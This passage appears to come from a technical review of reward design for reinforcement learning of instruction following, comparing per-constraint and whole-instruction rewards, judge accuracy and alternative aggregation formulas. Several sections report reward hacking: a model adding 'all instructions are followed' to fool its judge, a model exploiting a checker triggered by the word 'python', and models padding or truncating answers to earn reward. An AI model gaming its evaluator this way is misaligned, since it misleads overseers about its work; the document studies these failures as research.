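Training used direct preference optimization (DPO) instead of GRPO. Before training, the model wrote two responses to each prompt, and the higher-scoring one became the preferred response. Training used only the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one question. DPO makes the preferred responses more likely relative to the others. It uses only which response is better, so sparse rewards matter much less here than under GRPO. The comparison mainly tests which scoring method is more accurate at picking the better response.

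The starting model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Skywork and ArmoRM are off-the-shelf preference reward models. In the UltraFeedback row, the 72B judge rated four general qualities, such as helpfulness and honesty, and averaged the ratings. The InFoBench column shows the share of individual requirements met, while in the other columns a response passes only if it meets all of its requirements.

| Source of the preferences | IFEval, strict | IFEval, loose | InFoBench | FollowBench |
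| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 72.5 | 75.0 | 78.1 | 71.4 |
| Skywork, 27B | 68.0 | 75.8 | 82.0 | 69.5 |
| ArmoRM, 8B | 70.2 | 73.8 | 83.5 | 70.4 |
| 72B judge, UltraFeedback | 69.1 | 71.5 | 80.0 | 72.6 |
| 72B judge, one overall score | 68.9 | 73.0 | 76.1 | 70.3 |
| 72B judge and programs, checklist from drafts | 72.6 | 77.3 | 84.1 | 75.3 |
| 72B judge and programs, checklist from the request alone | 69.5 | 74.3 | 84.3 | 72.8 |

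(The UltraFeedback score on FollowBench is doubtful. The five level scores behind it average 70.1, and three of them are identical to those in the row for one overall score.)

The overall score is the best control because it came from the same judge, used a nearly identical prompt and also averaged 25 samples. Training on the checklist made from drafts beat training on the overall score by 3.7 and 4.3 points on IFEval, 8.0 on InFoBench and 5.0 on FollowBench. On strict IFEval, checklist training only moved the model's score from 72.5 to 72.6, so its lead there comes from the other rewards lowering the score.

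A checklist written from drafts also gives the judge information about failures it might otherwise miss, so this comparison changes the judge's information as well as the number of questions. The last row helps separate these effects because its checklists only split up the request. Their lead over the overall score shrinks to 0.6 and 1.3 points on IFEval and 2.5 on FollowBench, but remains 8.2 on InFoBench. Splitting the request thus seems to account for the whole gain on InFoBench, while much of the gain elsewhere depends on having good questions. The programs explain only part of that gain. Without them, the FollowBench score falls from 75.3 to 73.8, which is still 3.5 points higher than with the overall score.

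In one of the paper's examples, the judge gave overall scores of 100 to two Spanish translations, one correct and the other a jumble of fragments from several languages. With the checklist, it gave the correct translation 95.2 and the jumble 0.

The claim in the paper's title is too broad, because it doesn't hold for general conversation. On AlpacaEval, which compares responses to everyday requests, the model trained with Skywork won 44.8% of comparisons and the checklist model won 36.2%. The gains also can't be compared with those of Ren and colleagues, because the starting scores differ. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before further training, scores 71.4 on FollowBench in this paper and 55.1 in theirs.

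### One score from a judge that has the list

A judge can also read a list of criteria and still return a single score. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, call this implicit aggregation. In their explicit aggregation, the judge decides on each criterion separately and a formula combines the results:

$$R_{\text{explicit}} = \frac{\sum_k w_k r_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

With equal weights $w_k$, this is the pass-rate reward. Gunjal and colleagues set the weights by hand to 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. For implicit aggregation, the judge received the criteria with their labels and rated the response from 1 to 10.

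"Rubrics as Rewards" trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 20,000 medical questions and, in separate runs, on about 20,000 science questions. Each question had 7.5 criteria on average, and GPT-4o-mini either judged each criterion separately (explicit aggregation) or gave one overall score based on all of them (implicit aggregation). Implicit aggregation did best overall on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics by physicians, and GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Explicit aggregation did worse on HealthBench even though HealthBench also adds up points for separate criteria.

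A rubric helped even when the judge gave one overall score instead of separate verdicts. In a smaller experiment on HealthBench, a model trained with a judge that had no rubric reached 23.9%. It reached 32.0% when the judge had a rubric that a language model wrote from the question alone, and 35.9% when the rubric writer also had a reference answer.

Gunjal and colleagues suggest that fixed weights are brittle. The wording of some criteria may also have hurt the explicit reward. Gunjal and colleagues say they phrased pitfalls positively, so that meeting one earns credit. Yet their prompt for writing medical rubrics asks for pitfalls that begin "Does not mention" or "Recommends", and one printed example is "Does not mention the risks associated with rapid overcorrection". If that criterion is read literally, a response meets it by leaving out the risks, and the formula would reward the omission.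 A judge giving an overall score could interpret the criterion as intended. It is unclear whether the training runs used criteria worded this way, but pitfalls make up about 13% of the medical criteria.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions three times with each reward, using the same criteria throughout. Both judges read the whole list of criteria in one call. One returned a yes or no for each criterion, and these were combined in a weighted sum. The other returned a single overall score from 1 to 10.

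| Reward | Criteria specific to each question | Physicians' general criteria, not used in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of separate verdicts | 32.1 ± 1.2 | 26.0 ± 2.2 |
| One overall score | 34.9 ± 0.1 | 36.7 ± 0.1 |

The overall score did better on both measures, by far more than the variation between runs. Both judges needed only one call, so the number of calls can't explain the difference. Badly chosen weights probably don't explain it either, because tripling the weight of critical criteria and dropping duplicates left the weighted sum at 25.3 on the physicians' criteria. The overall score also did better in all three dialogue runs, but in science it recovered little of what the sum had lost. Both medical models fell well below the untrained one on the physicians' criteria, partly because they learned to pad their answers.

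The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) reports a similar result for a medical model, but it reversed when the scores were adjusted for length. After 200 training steps, separate scoring led overall scoring on HealthBench Hard (56.19 to 50.50) and HealthBench Professional (68.30 to 64.07). With the adjustment, overall scoring led on both Hard (31.94 to 3.82) and Professional (53.45 to 44.57), because separate scoring had produced answers about twice as long. The report suggests that an overall score stops rising once further points no longer change the judge's impression, whereas a sum of separate scores rises with each point.

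A user's constraints seldom let a response keep gaining reward indefinitely in this way. Adding a fourth bullet point to the water announcement can't increase its reward, and padding it would break the word limit.

### Do the results conflict?

*Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (Bi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on reasoning problems. Qwen3-32B either checked each response against separate criteria or gave it one score by comparing it with a reference answer. Separate criteria gave the best average among the runs that learned only from the model's own unaided attempts. The reward based on separate criteria also gave full marks to any response that passed all the factual criteria, even if its reasoning failed other criteria.

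| Comparison | What the overall judge had | What it returned | Better reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ren and colleagues, QwQ-32B | the constraints | 0 or 1 | separate |
| Viswanathan and colleagues | the request only | 0 to 100 | separate |
| Bi and colleagues | a reference answer | a graded score | separate |
| Gunjal and colleagues | the rubric | 1 to 10 | overall |
| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, medicine and dialogue | the rubric | 1 to 10 | overall |
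| *KMed-31B Technical Report* | the rubric | one score | separate, or overall after adjusting for length |

Ren and colleagues found that separate judgements worked better than one overall judgement, while *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal and colleagues) found the opposite, but they tested different rewards. If a response misses one of five constraints, Ren and colleagues' overall judge should give it 0, the same as a response that misses all five. The judge in *Rubrics as Rewards* could give it an 8. An overall score did better only when the judge had a rubric and could give partial credit.

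The tasks also differ. A medical rubric is someone's estimate of what a good answer contains, so an overall judge can improve on it by ignoring a trivial criterion. In instruction following, the user has asked for each constraint, so a judge that ignores one is making a mistake. None of these papers compares a graded overall score with separate verdicts when both judges have the same list of a user's constraints. Until someone does, Ren and colleagues' result is more relevant to instruction following, though it is based on a single model.

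Separate judgements should also be more informative in theory. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) considers a judge that compares two responses on $K$ equally weighted criteria at once. A difference on one criterion makes up only $1/K$ of the overall difference, and the signal about that criterion shrinks on the order of $1/K^2$. With five criteria, the signal is about a twenty-fifth of what the judge would provide by comparing the responses on that criterion alone.

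This overstates the case for the pass-rate reward, which also merges the criteria into one number before GRPO uses them. If each separate verdict has an independent error as large as that of one overall score, averaging $K$ verdicts divides the error variance by $K$ and shrinks the signal to $1/K$, or a fifth with five criteria. Separate judging would still have an advantage, but a smaller one, and errors that the verdicts share would reduce it further.

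### The cost of separate judgments

Scoring each criterion in a separate call multiplies the number of judge calls by the number of criteria. With 16 responses per question and 7.5 criteria, as in *Rubrics as Rewards*, this takes 120 calls per question, compared with 16 for an overall score. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) still uses one judge query per criterion.

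Waiting time need not grow as fast as the number of judge calls. Ren and colleagues found that QwQ-32B took only 4–10% longer to judge constraints separately than to judge the whole instruction at once, though they don't say whether they timed one response or a whole group. If the calls ran in parallel, these times are a poor guide to total computation, because the judge has to read the same response again in every call.

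Repeated sampling adds to the computing time. Viswanathan and colleagues needed about 92 hours on eight H100 processors to score their training responses with 25 samples per question, while training the model took about 3 hours. Using five samples cut the scoring time to 40 hours and worked about as well on IFEval and InFoBench, but the gains on FollowBench became less consistent.

A developer can avoid most of these calls by asking the judge for every verdict in one response. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did this for its weighted sum. Its rubrics had 20 to 30 criteria and each training step produced 512 responses, so separate calls would have meant more than 10,000 per step. However, some judges miss more violations when they check several constraints together. A developer can also reduce calls by checking fewer criteria. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) chooses the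 most informative criteria with the kind of statistical model that test designers use to analyze exam questions. Training this way took about half as many requests and kept scores close to those from judging every criterion.

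## Training runs that vary the accuracy of the checks

The results of a reward's checks have to be right often enough to be worth learning from, however the reward combines them. Zeng and colleagues argue that accuracy matters more than variety, and that a model learns more from a few kinds of constraint that programs can check than from a wide range that a judge has to assess. They used the all-pass reward in every run, so their experiments compare checkers and training data, not constraint-level and instruction-level rewards. Peng and colleagues trained on the same collection of instructions with a different reward, and their results suggest nearly the opposite.

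### Hard constraints, soft constraints or both

Zeng and colleagues started from VerInstruct, the 22,000 instructions that Peng and colleagues built for *VERIF*. They made one training set with only hard constraints, one with only soft constraints and one with both. Programs checked the hard constraints and Qwen3-32B judged the soft ones. The researchers trained four models on each set with GRPO and used five benchmarks to measure the share of requests for which a model satisfied every constraint.

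| Model | Average: before | Average: hard only | Average: soft only | Average: both | CFBench: before | CFBench: hard only | CFBench: soft only | CFBench: both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 51.56 | 57.85 | 55.18 | 57.26 | 44 | 49 | 47 | 51 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 61.98 | 64.70 | 62.43 | 65.03 | 57 | 60 | 58 | 60 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.58 | 62.37 | 61.54 | 61.96 | 55 | 57 | 56 | 57 |
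| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 40.65 | 46.50 | 44.11 | 46.74 | 17 | 22 | 22 | 25 |

Training on hard constraints beat training on soft ones for all four models, by 2.0 points on average. Compared with training on a mix of both, it did better for two models and worse for two, with a mean difference of 0.1 points. The paper's abstract nevertheless claims that hard-only models "consistently outperform" those trained on mixed data. On CFBench, which includes soft constraints, mixed training did at least as well as hard-only training for all four models, and led by two points for one and three for another.

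The five-benchmark average also favors hard-only training, because three of the benchmarks contain only hard constraints. Hard-only training led soft-only training by 2.9 points on those three and by 0.8 points on the other two, CFBench and FollowBench. More surprisingly, training on hard constraints alone raised every model's CFBench score by two to five points.

It is unclear how much of the gap between hard-only and soft-only training comes from the accuracy of the checks. Zeng and colleagues write that 22.3% of the instances in VerInstruct have hard constraints and 77.7% have soft ones, but Peng and colleagues, who made the dataset, report these as shares of the constraints, not of the instructions. The average instruction has 6.2 constraints, so about 1.4 are hard and 4.8 are soft. If Zeng and colleagues made their training sets by deleting one kind of constraint from each instruction,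 the soft-only model had to satisfy more than three times as many constraints to earn a reward, and the judge had more to assess in each response.

They also cite the training curves, in which the soft-only model earned rewards about 4% higher than the hard-only model's but scored 2% lower on tests. They conclude that the soft-only model learned to exploit the judge. It may have, but a lenient judge gives high rewards from the first step, whatever the model has learned. Better evidence would be the judge's scores rising during training while accurate scores for the same responses stall.

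### Adding false passes on purpose

Zeng and colleagues varied accuracy directly by repeating the hard-only training with artificial false passes, setting the reward to 1 with probability $p$ regardless of the response. At $p$ = 10%, the scores did not fall, and the IFEval score rose slightly. At higher values of $p$, up to 90%, performance declined overall.

They suggest that a little noise leaves most rankings within a group intact and also encourages exploration. The rankings alone could explain the result. A successful response always gets 1 and a failing one gets 1 with probability $p$, so the expected difference between them is $1-p$. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which the noise also changes. If a share $P$ of the responses truly succeed and the group is large, the gap between the average advantages of successful and failing responses shrinks to this fraction of its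 noise-free size:

$$\sqrt{\frac{(1-p)P}{p+(1-p)P}}$$

When 60% of responses to an instruction succeed, 10% noise leaves 92% of the gap and 50% noise leaves 61%. When only 10% succeed, the same noise levels leave 69% and 30%. The average rewards in Zeng and colleagues' training curves are mostly above 0.55, so we would expect a small loss at 10% noise. False passes do more harm on difficult instructions, where wrongly rewarded failures can easily outnumber real successes.

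Zeng and colleagues then tried to match the artificial noise to their judge, which had caught 50 to 60 percentage points fewer violations than the programs did. At $p$ = 50%, the noisy hard-only model scored within half a point of the soft-only and mixed models on IFEval. They take this as evidence that the accuracy of the checks, rather than the kind of constraint, explains the scores. The match is loose because their noise passes a failing response half the time however many constraints it violates, whereas a real judge is less likely to pass a response with several violations than one with a single violation. In their main results for the same model, the mix is two points ahead of hard-only training on CFBench, although they write that hard-only training clearly beats the mix there.

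The effect of errors in the checks depends on where they fall as well as how many there are. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained models on short Python problems with three tests each, using the share of tests passed as the reward. They reversed 10% of the test results in four patterns. The table gives the final score on new problems, which is also roughly the share of tests passed.

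| Which results they reversed together | Qwen3-8B | GLM4-9B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (accurate tests) | 88.4 | 88.4 |
| All tests for all responses in a group | 88.3 | 89.5 |
| One test for all responses in a group | 88.1 | 86.9 |
| All tests for one response | 86.3 | 83.5 |
| Each result independently | 85.2 | 86.4 |

When an error reverses every result in a group, all the advantages change sign. At a 10% error rate, this happens to one group for every nine correct ones, so the average update still goes in the correct direction. An error in a single response changes its rank within the group. The last two rows did worse for both models, although some entries come from only one or two runs. Neither of those two patterns was worse than the other for both models, so the experiment doesn't show whether errors in single results do more damage than errors in whole responses.

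The type of error also matters somewhat. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) tested random errors on programming problems with a reward of 0 or 1. Its theory predicts that learning speed is proportional to $1-w-f$, where $w$ is the rate of wrongful rejections and $f$ is the rate of false passes. When $1-w-f$ was 0.3, the model solved 14.6% of problems if most errors were false passes and 16.0% if most were wrongful rejections, compared with 20.8% with accurate checks.

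### Mistakes that a model can learn to trigger

Artificial noise is random, but a judge's mistakes depend on what the response says. Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and concluded that whether errors are random matters more than how often they occur. Random errors mostly slow learning, while false passes that a model can learn to trigger may stop its progress or ruin the model. In one experiment they describe, Egashira and colleagues used a checker that passed any arithmetic answer containing the word "python". The trained model solved 0.6% of the problems, compared with 85.6% when trained with an accurate checker. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to use it.

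He and colleagues saw a milder case in instruction following. Early in their work, Llama 4 Maverick began adding claims such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, which misled the judge. They found the judge they had trained on expert labels harder to fool than the untrained one, but their evidence is examples rather than scores.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured how such mistakes build up. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with a constraint-level reward, the weighted share of criteria met. The two runs in each subject differed only in the judge. On medical criteria, the weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three frontier models 83% of the time, and the stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, 92%. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge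 had newly credited and measured the share that all three panel models rejected.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The two judges differed by nine points in agreement before training, but the models trained with them differed much more in what they learned. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the other model kept improving. About a third of the wrong credits were for criteria with several parts when the response had met only some of them. A finer rubric might have prevented some of these mistakes, so a judge's accuracy can depend on how finely the rubric divides the requirements.

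Plesner and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used a judge model to predict test results instead of running the tests. With a 30B judge, the trained model's final score was 86.9, close to the 88.4 it reached with real tests. With a 4B judge, its score peaked early and then fell to 65.2, while the scores the judge gave it kept rising. They did one training run with each judge.

### A recipe for accuracy that also reduces sparsity

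Zeng and colleagues propose a remedy they call high-precision proxy training. They first run a pilot of about five training passes over the full dataset and drop every instruction on which the model never earned a reward. They then allow each remaining instruction at most one soft constraint.

| Training data for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Average | IFEval | CFBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard and soft constraints, unfiltered | 57.26 | 78.37 | 51 |
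| After dropping unsolved instructions | 62.73 | 85.03 | 54 |
| Also limited to one soft constraint | 64.79 | 87.25 | 57 |

The full recipe beats the ordinary mix by 7.5 points, and 5.5 of these come from dropping unsolved instructions. This step reduces sparsity by removing groups that waste computation, so each batch contains more instructions from which the model can learn. Zeng and colleagues describe the step as removing noise, but it is hard to see how it could. Under the all-pass reward, an instruction on which every response scores 0 gives GRPO no signal, accurate or inaccurate. The filter also can't remove false passes, because an instruction stays in the dataset if the judge wrongly passes even one response to it.

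Limiting the number of soft constraints could help because judges are more accurate when they have fewer constraints to assess, or because a shorter list is easier to satisfy in full.

The same ambiguity affects another of their experiments, in which they trained on a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of the constraints in each instruction. Scores rose noticeably when they trained on a quarter of the constraints, then fell slightly as they included more. They conclude that variety brings little benefit, but the experiment changes the number of constraints per instruction, and the dataset as a whole could contain nearly the same kinds of constraint at every setting. Adding constraints also makes it rarer for a response to satisfy all of them, which could hide a benefit from variety.

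Training with the pass-rate reward on both the filtered and the unfiltered data would help distinguish between the explanations. That reward already gives a signal for many instructions that the model never fully solves, so if the filter works by making rewards less sparse, it should help less with the pass-rate reward.

The recipe also saves time, because the judge has less to assess. With the 32B model, a training step took 8.23 minutes instead of 19.63, a 58% reduction. This figure excludes the pilot. At the batch size in Zeng and colleagues' settings, the pilot's five passes through 22,000 instructions would take about 860 steps, more than the main training's 600. The pilot could cancel the saving unless it can be reused for several later runs or used a model that needs less compute.

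### Leaving soft constraints in without rewarding them

The *VERIF* reward averages two all-pass results, one for the hard constraints and one for the soft ones, so it lies between the constraint level and the instruction level. Peng and colleagues trained TULU 3 SFT, an 8B model, with the full reward and with versions that had parts removed or replaced. The middle column gives third-turn scores on Multi-IF, which extends IFEval to three-turn conversations in several languages.

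| Checks used in training | IFEval (strict) | Multi-IF | CFBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63.0 |
| Programs for hard, QwQ-32B for soft (*VERIF*) | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72.0 |
| QwQ-32B for everything | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70.0 |
| QwQ-32B for soft, hard not checked | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73.0 |
| Programs for hard, soft not checked | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59.0 |
| Programs for hard, Qwen2.5-72B for soft | 76.9 | 48.5 | 71.0 |
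| Programs for hard, IF-Verifier-7B for soft | 80.0 | 52.7 | 70.0 |

Removing the judge lowered the CFBench score from 72.0 to 59.0, four points below the untrained model's score. If the score is close to the percentage of individual constraints met, as is probable, unmet constraints rose from about 28% to 41%. Even on IFEval, which has only hard constraints, rewarding only hard constraints did slightly worse than rewarding only soft ones. Zeng and colleagues found the reverse on both benchmarks with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

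The results most likely differ because "hard only" meant different things. Zeng and colleagues describe training sets that contain only hard constraints, while Peng and colleagues changed the checks and apparently left the instructions as they were. Under Peng and colleagues' approach, the building manager's request would still ask for a friendly tone, but a response that opened with "Listen up" would earn full marks if it met the word limit and included "plumber". This kind of training can teach a model that it may ignore requests about tone, whereas a model trained on instructions that never mention tone has no such requests to ignore. If so, the two results are compatible, and a developer can leave soft constraints out of the training instructions with little harm but should not include them without rewarding them.

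Other differences may contribute. Peng and colleagues used QwQ-32B, which was a better judge of soft constraints than Qwen3-32B in Zeng and colleagues' measurements. Peng and colleagues also started from a model that had only supervised training, so a reward for soft constraints may have improved it more. They chose each run's checkpoint by its IFEval score, and that checkpoint may not have been the best one for CFBench.

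Even when programs check hard constraints accurately, a model can earn reward while ignoring the task. *LIFT* (2026) describes a run in which Qwen2.5-7B earned full reward whenever programs found every constraint satisfied, whether or not the response answered the question. The median answer shrank from 114 words to 18 over 390 steps, and many high-scoring responses were fragments. How easily a model can do this depends on the dataset. VerInstruct may offer some protection, because Peng and colleagues based its length constraints on the lengths of real answers.

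### Accuracy and the level of the reward

None of these runs varies only the level of the reward. Zeng and colleagues always used the all-pass reward, Mahmoud and colleagues always gave partial credit, as did Plesner and colleagues, and the *VERIF* experiments always used a reward between the two. Inaccurate checks hurt training in all of these settings, so accuracy matters at both levels.

When programs did all the checking and the instructions contained only constraints, switching between the all-pass and pass-rate rewards changed average scores by less than a point. In the *VERIF* experiments, using QwQ-32B instead of programs to judge the hard constraints lowered scores by only two to three points, although QwQ-32B had missed far more hard violations than the programs did in Zeng and colleagues' test. If QwQ-32B gave one verdict for the whole list, this run also replaced half credit with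 an all-pass reward. In Plesner and colleagues' programming runs, the 4B judge lowered scores by more than 20 points, while the 30B judge lowered them by only 1.5. A developer with a poor judge would thus probably gain more from a better judge than from a different reward formula. With a good judge, the choice of judge and the choice of formula may matter about equally.

A poor judge can also hide the effect of the reward formula. Suppose an instruction has four soft constraints, all of which the judge passes, and one hard constraint, checked by a program. The hard constraint alone then determines the reward, which is 1 or 0 under the all-pass formula, 1 or 0.8 under the pass-rate formula, and 1 or 0.5 under the *VERIF* formula. GRPO's normalization removes these differences in scale, so all three produce identical advantages. VerInstruct averages only 1.4 hard constraints per instruction,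 so such cases are common if the judge is lenient enough. Comparing constraint-level and instruction-level rewards on data like this would show little difference, even if the choice mattered a great deal with an accurate judge.

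## Other ways to combine constraint results into one reward

In 2026, several groups proposed alternatives to the mean and the product that still give GRPO a single number for each response. Most of the evidence comes from researchers testing their own methods with settings, baselines and sometimes test prompts they chose, so gains of a point or two may not appear in other setups.

The three drafts of the water announcement from earlier show how the rules differ. The table adds what a checker would measure in each draft.

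| | Under 60 words | Exactly three bullets | "Plumber" | Results | Pass-rate reward | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Draft 1 | 45 words | 3 bullets | absent | (1,1,0) | 0.67 | +1.41 |
| Draft 2 | 61 words | 4 bullets | present | (0,0,1) | 0.33 | −0.71 |
| Draft 3 | 50 words | 6 bullets | absent | (1,0,0) | 0.33 | −0.71 |

Draft 1 stays on top under almost every rule. The rules disagree mostly about Draft 2, the only draft that contains the keyword.

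### Credit for near misses

Draft 2 is two words and one bullet over the limits, but a yes-or-no check treats it like a draft of 500 words with 20 bullets. Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeIF*, give partial credit according to the size of the miss. If the measured value lies a distance $d_k$ outside the allowed range, and $s_k$ is the typical size of that range, the credit for constraint $k$ is:

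$$g_k = e^{-3 d_k / s_k}$$

If a range has an upper limit, $s_k$ is its midpoint. Otherwise, $s_k$ is the lower limit, and it is never below 1. The word limit allows 0 to 59 words, so $s_k$ is 29.5 and Draft 2 earns 0.82 for its length. It earns 0.37 for its fourth bullet. A missing keyword earns 0.05.

The full reward adds the average credit for the violated constraints, $F$, to the number of satisfied constraints, $m$:

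$$R = \frac{1}{n}\left(m + \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{k \in F} g_k\right)$$

The added credit is always less than the credit for meeting one more constraint, so a response that meets more constraints always gets a higher reward. The three drafts get rewards of 0.68, 0.53 and 0.35, which GRPO turns into advantages of +1.19, +0.07 and −1.26. Draft 2's advantage is now slightly positive, so training no longer makes it less likely. Without the bound, a plain average of the credits would give Draft 2 a reward of 0.73 and rank it above Draft 1, even though Draft 1 meets twice as many constraints.

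This rule needs a measurable distance from the target, which a requirement such as a friendly tone doesn't obviously have. The method gives every failed yes-or-no requirement the same score of 0.05. Graded rewards also rarely tie, so GRPO's division by the standard deviation can make the advantages from a difference of one or two words as large as those from a much bigger difference.

Wen and colleagues trained two models on 16,968 instructions with up to 12 constraints each. Many constraints apply to individual parts of the response, such as each paragraph. A judge wrote and ran a short program to measure each response. The table shows the share of requests for which the response satisfied every constraint under strict scoring.

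| Model | Reward | Their own test | IFEval | IFBench | IFHierBench | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | before training | 5.2 | 81.7 | 29.7 | 15.0 | 32.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | all-pass | 10.5 | 85.4 | 47.7 | 17.3 | 40.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | pass-rate | 12.8 | 85.8 | 48.0 | 18.8 | 41.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | graded, no bound | 14.1 | 87.2 | 48.0 | 20.7 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | graded, bounded | 15.3 | 88.2 | 49.7 | 18.8 | 43.0 |
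| Qwen3-8B | before training | 7.2 | 85.0 | 31.0 | 15.0 | 34.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | all-pass | 14.2 | 87.1 | 45.7 | 18.2 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | pass-rate | 17.7 | 88.4 | 51.0 | 20.5 | 44.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | graded, no bound | 16.0 | 88.4 | 50.3 | 21.3 | 44.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | graded, bounded | 19.6 | 90.4 | 53.7 | 21.7 | 46.4 |

The bounded reward leads the pass-rate reward by just under two points for each model. The bound seems to matter for the 8B model, which gained nothing from graded credit without it. The results across constraints also fit the explanation that near-miss credit helps most when full success is rare. On the paper's own test, the 4B model's success rate with the graded reward was 2.5 points higher on constraints that cover the whole response and 7.6 points higher on nested ones, such as a rule for the last sentence of every paragraph.

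Still, the table gives one score per reward, and Wen and colleagues used IFEval, one of the four tests, to choose which checkpoint to report.

The same runs provide a fourth direct comparison of the two plain rewards. The pass-rate reward beat the all-pass reward by 1.1 points for the 4B model and 3.1 for the 8B model, a larger lead than small models showed on instructions made up only of constraints. Sparse rewards are a natural explanation, since these instructions are very hard. However, the 4B model gained less from partial credit than the 8B model, when it should have gained more if sparse rewards were the cause.

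### Rewards that follow the logic of the instruction

Taking the mean or the product treats every constraint as if it applied at once. Real requests also contain steps ("first write an outline, then a summary") and conditions ("if the text contains code, explain it, otherwise summarize it"). With a plain mean, a response can earn credit for a step that no longer makes sense, or lose it for ignoring a branch that didn't apply.

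Ren, He and colleagues (2026), in *LSRIF*, use a different formula for each structure. Parallel constraints keep the pass-rate reward. In a sequence, each failed step multiplies the credit for every later step by $\gamma$, which they set to 0.5:

$$R_{\text{seq}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} r_k\,\gamma^{\,(\text{number of failed steps before } k)}$$

With $\gamma = 1$ this would be the pass rate, and with $\gamma = 0$ it would count only the steps before the first failure. For a condition, the reward is the result on the branch that applies.

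Suppose the three columns of results came from steps in that order. Draft 1 would keep its 0.67 and Draft 3 its 0.33, but Draft 2 would fall to 0.08 because it failed the first two steps and passed only the third. If the manager had instead written "If the notice is under 60 words, use three bullets; otherwise, include the word 'plumber'", Drafts 1 and 2 would both earn 1 and Draft 3 would earn 0. Draft 2 can therefore be the worst response in the group or a perfect one with the same constraint results, depending on how the request connects the constraints.

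The formula checks the condition on the response. This works when the model controls what the condition tests, such as the notice's length, but two responses to the same prompt may then be scored on different constraints. If the condition is about the user's text, an error in checking it makes the formula use the wrong branch to calculate the reward.

Ren and colleagues trained models on about 38,500 instructions, 55% of them sequential or conditional. Their main results compare trained models with untrained ones, which doesn't isolate the reward. They tested it against plain averaging on one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B:

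| Training | IFEval (loose) | CFBench | AIME 2024 (mathematics) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 61.7 | 36.0 | 53.4 |
| Plain average for every instruction | 68.6 | 42.0 | 52.4 |
| Rewards that follow the logic | 71.5 | 47.0 | 55.1 |
| Same rewards, no sequential data | 69.9 | 44.0 | 54.0 |
| Same rewards, no conditional data | 69.7 | 44.0 | 51.6 |

Plain averaging produced 6.9 of the 9.8 points gained on IFEval and 6 of the 11 gained on CFBench. The remaining 2.9 points on IFEval, about 16 prompts, are a little puzzling because IFEval's constraints are parallel. Perhaps wrong rewards on sequential and conditional instructions interfered with learning in general. A comparison on new sequential and conditional prompts would test the idea more directly. Ren and colleagues tested nested instructions, but compared their results with those of the untrained model.

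### Standardizing each constraint before averaging

GRPO adds up the results and then standardizes the total. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, reverse the order. Let $p_k$ be the share of responses in the group that meet constraint $k$. For results of 0 or 1, the standardized result of response $i$ and the average over constraints are:

$$z_{ik} = \frac{r_{ik} - p_k}{\sqrt{p_k(1-p_k)}} \qquad\qquad A_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} z_{ik}$$

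(Liu and colleagues add the terms instead of averaging them, which only changes the scale for a given instruction.) The last step standardizes the advantages across the whole training batch instead of within each group.

GDPO is meant to preserve the size of the reward gap between two responses, which reduces the low-variance amplification described earlier. With two constraints and two responses, GDPO's advantages are twice as large when the better response satisfies two more constraints than the other as when it satisfies one more. GRPO's advantages are the same in both cases.

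GDPO does much less to break ties. Liu and colleagues give an example with three responses that each meet one of two constraints, so the results are (1,1,0) on one constraint and (0,0,1) on the other. The two sets of standardized results are exact opposites and add up to zero, so all three responses get zero advantage, although Liu and colleagues write that their advantages are non-zero. GDPO also leaves Drafts 2 and 3 tied, because in a group of three every constraint with mixed results has the same standard deviation.

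In larger groups, GDPO amounts to a weighted pass rate in which constraint $k$ has the weight $1/\sqrt{p_k(1-p_k)}$. In a group of eight, this weight is 3.0 if one or seven responses meet the constraint and 2.0 if four do. The easiest constraints therefore get as much extra weight as the hardest, and no weight is more than about 1.5 times another. Zhang, Yin and colleagues propose a more selective method, scarcity-aware rewards, to counter the drift towards easy constraints. According to Yamashita and colleagues, this method bases the reward for a constraint on how rarely responses satisfy it. In *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026) also shift the weights during training towards criteria that the current model can learn from.

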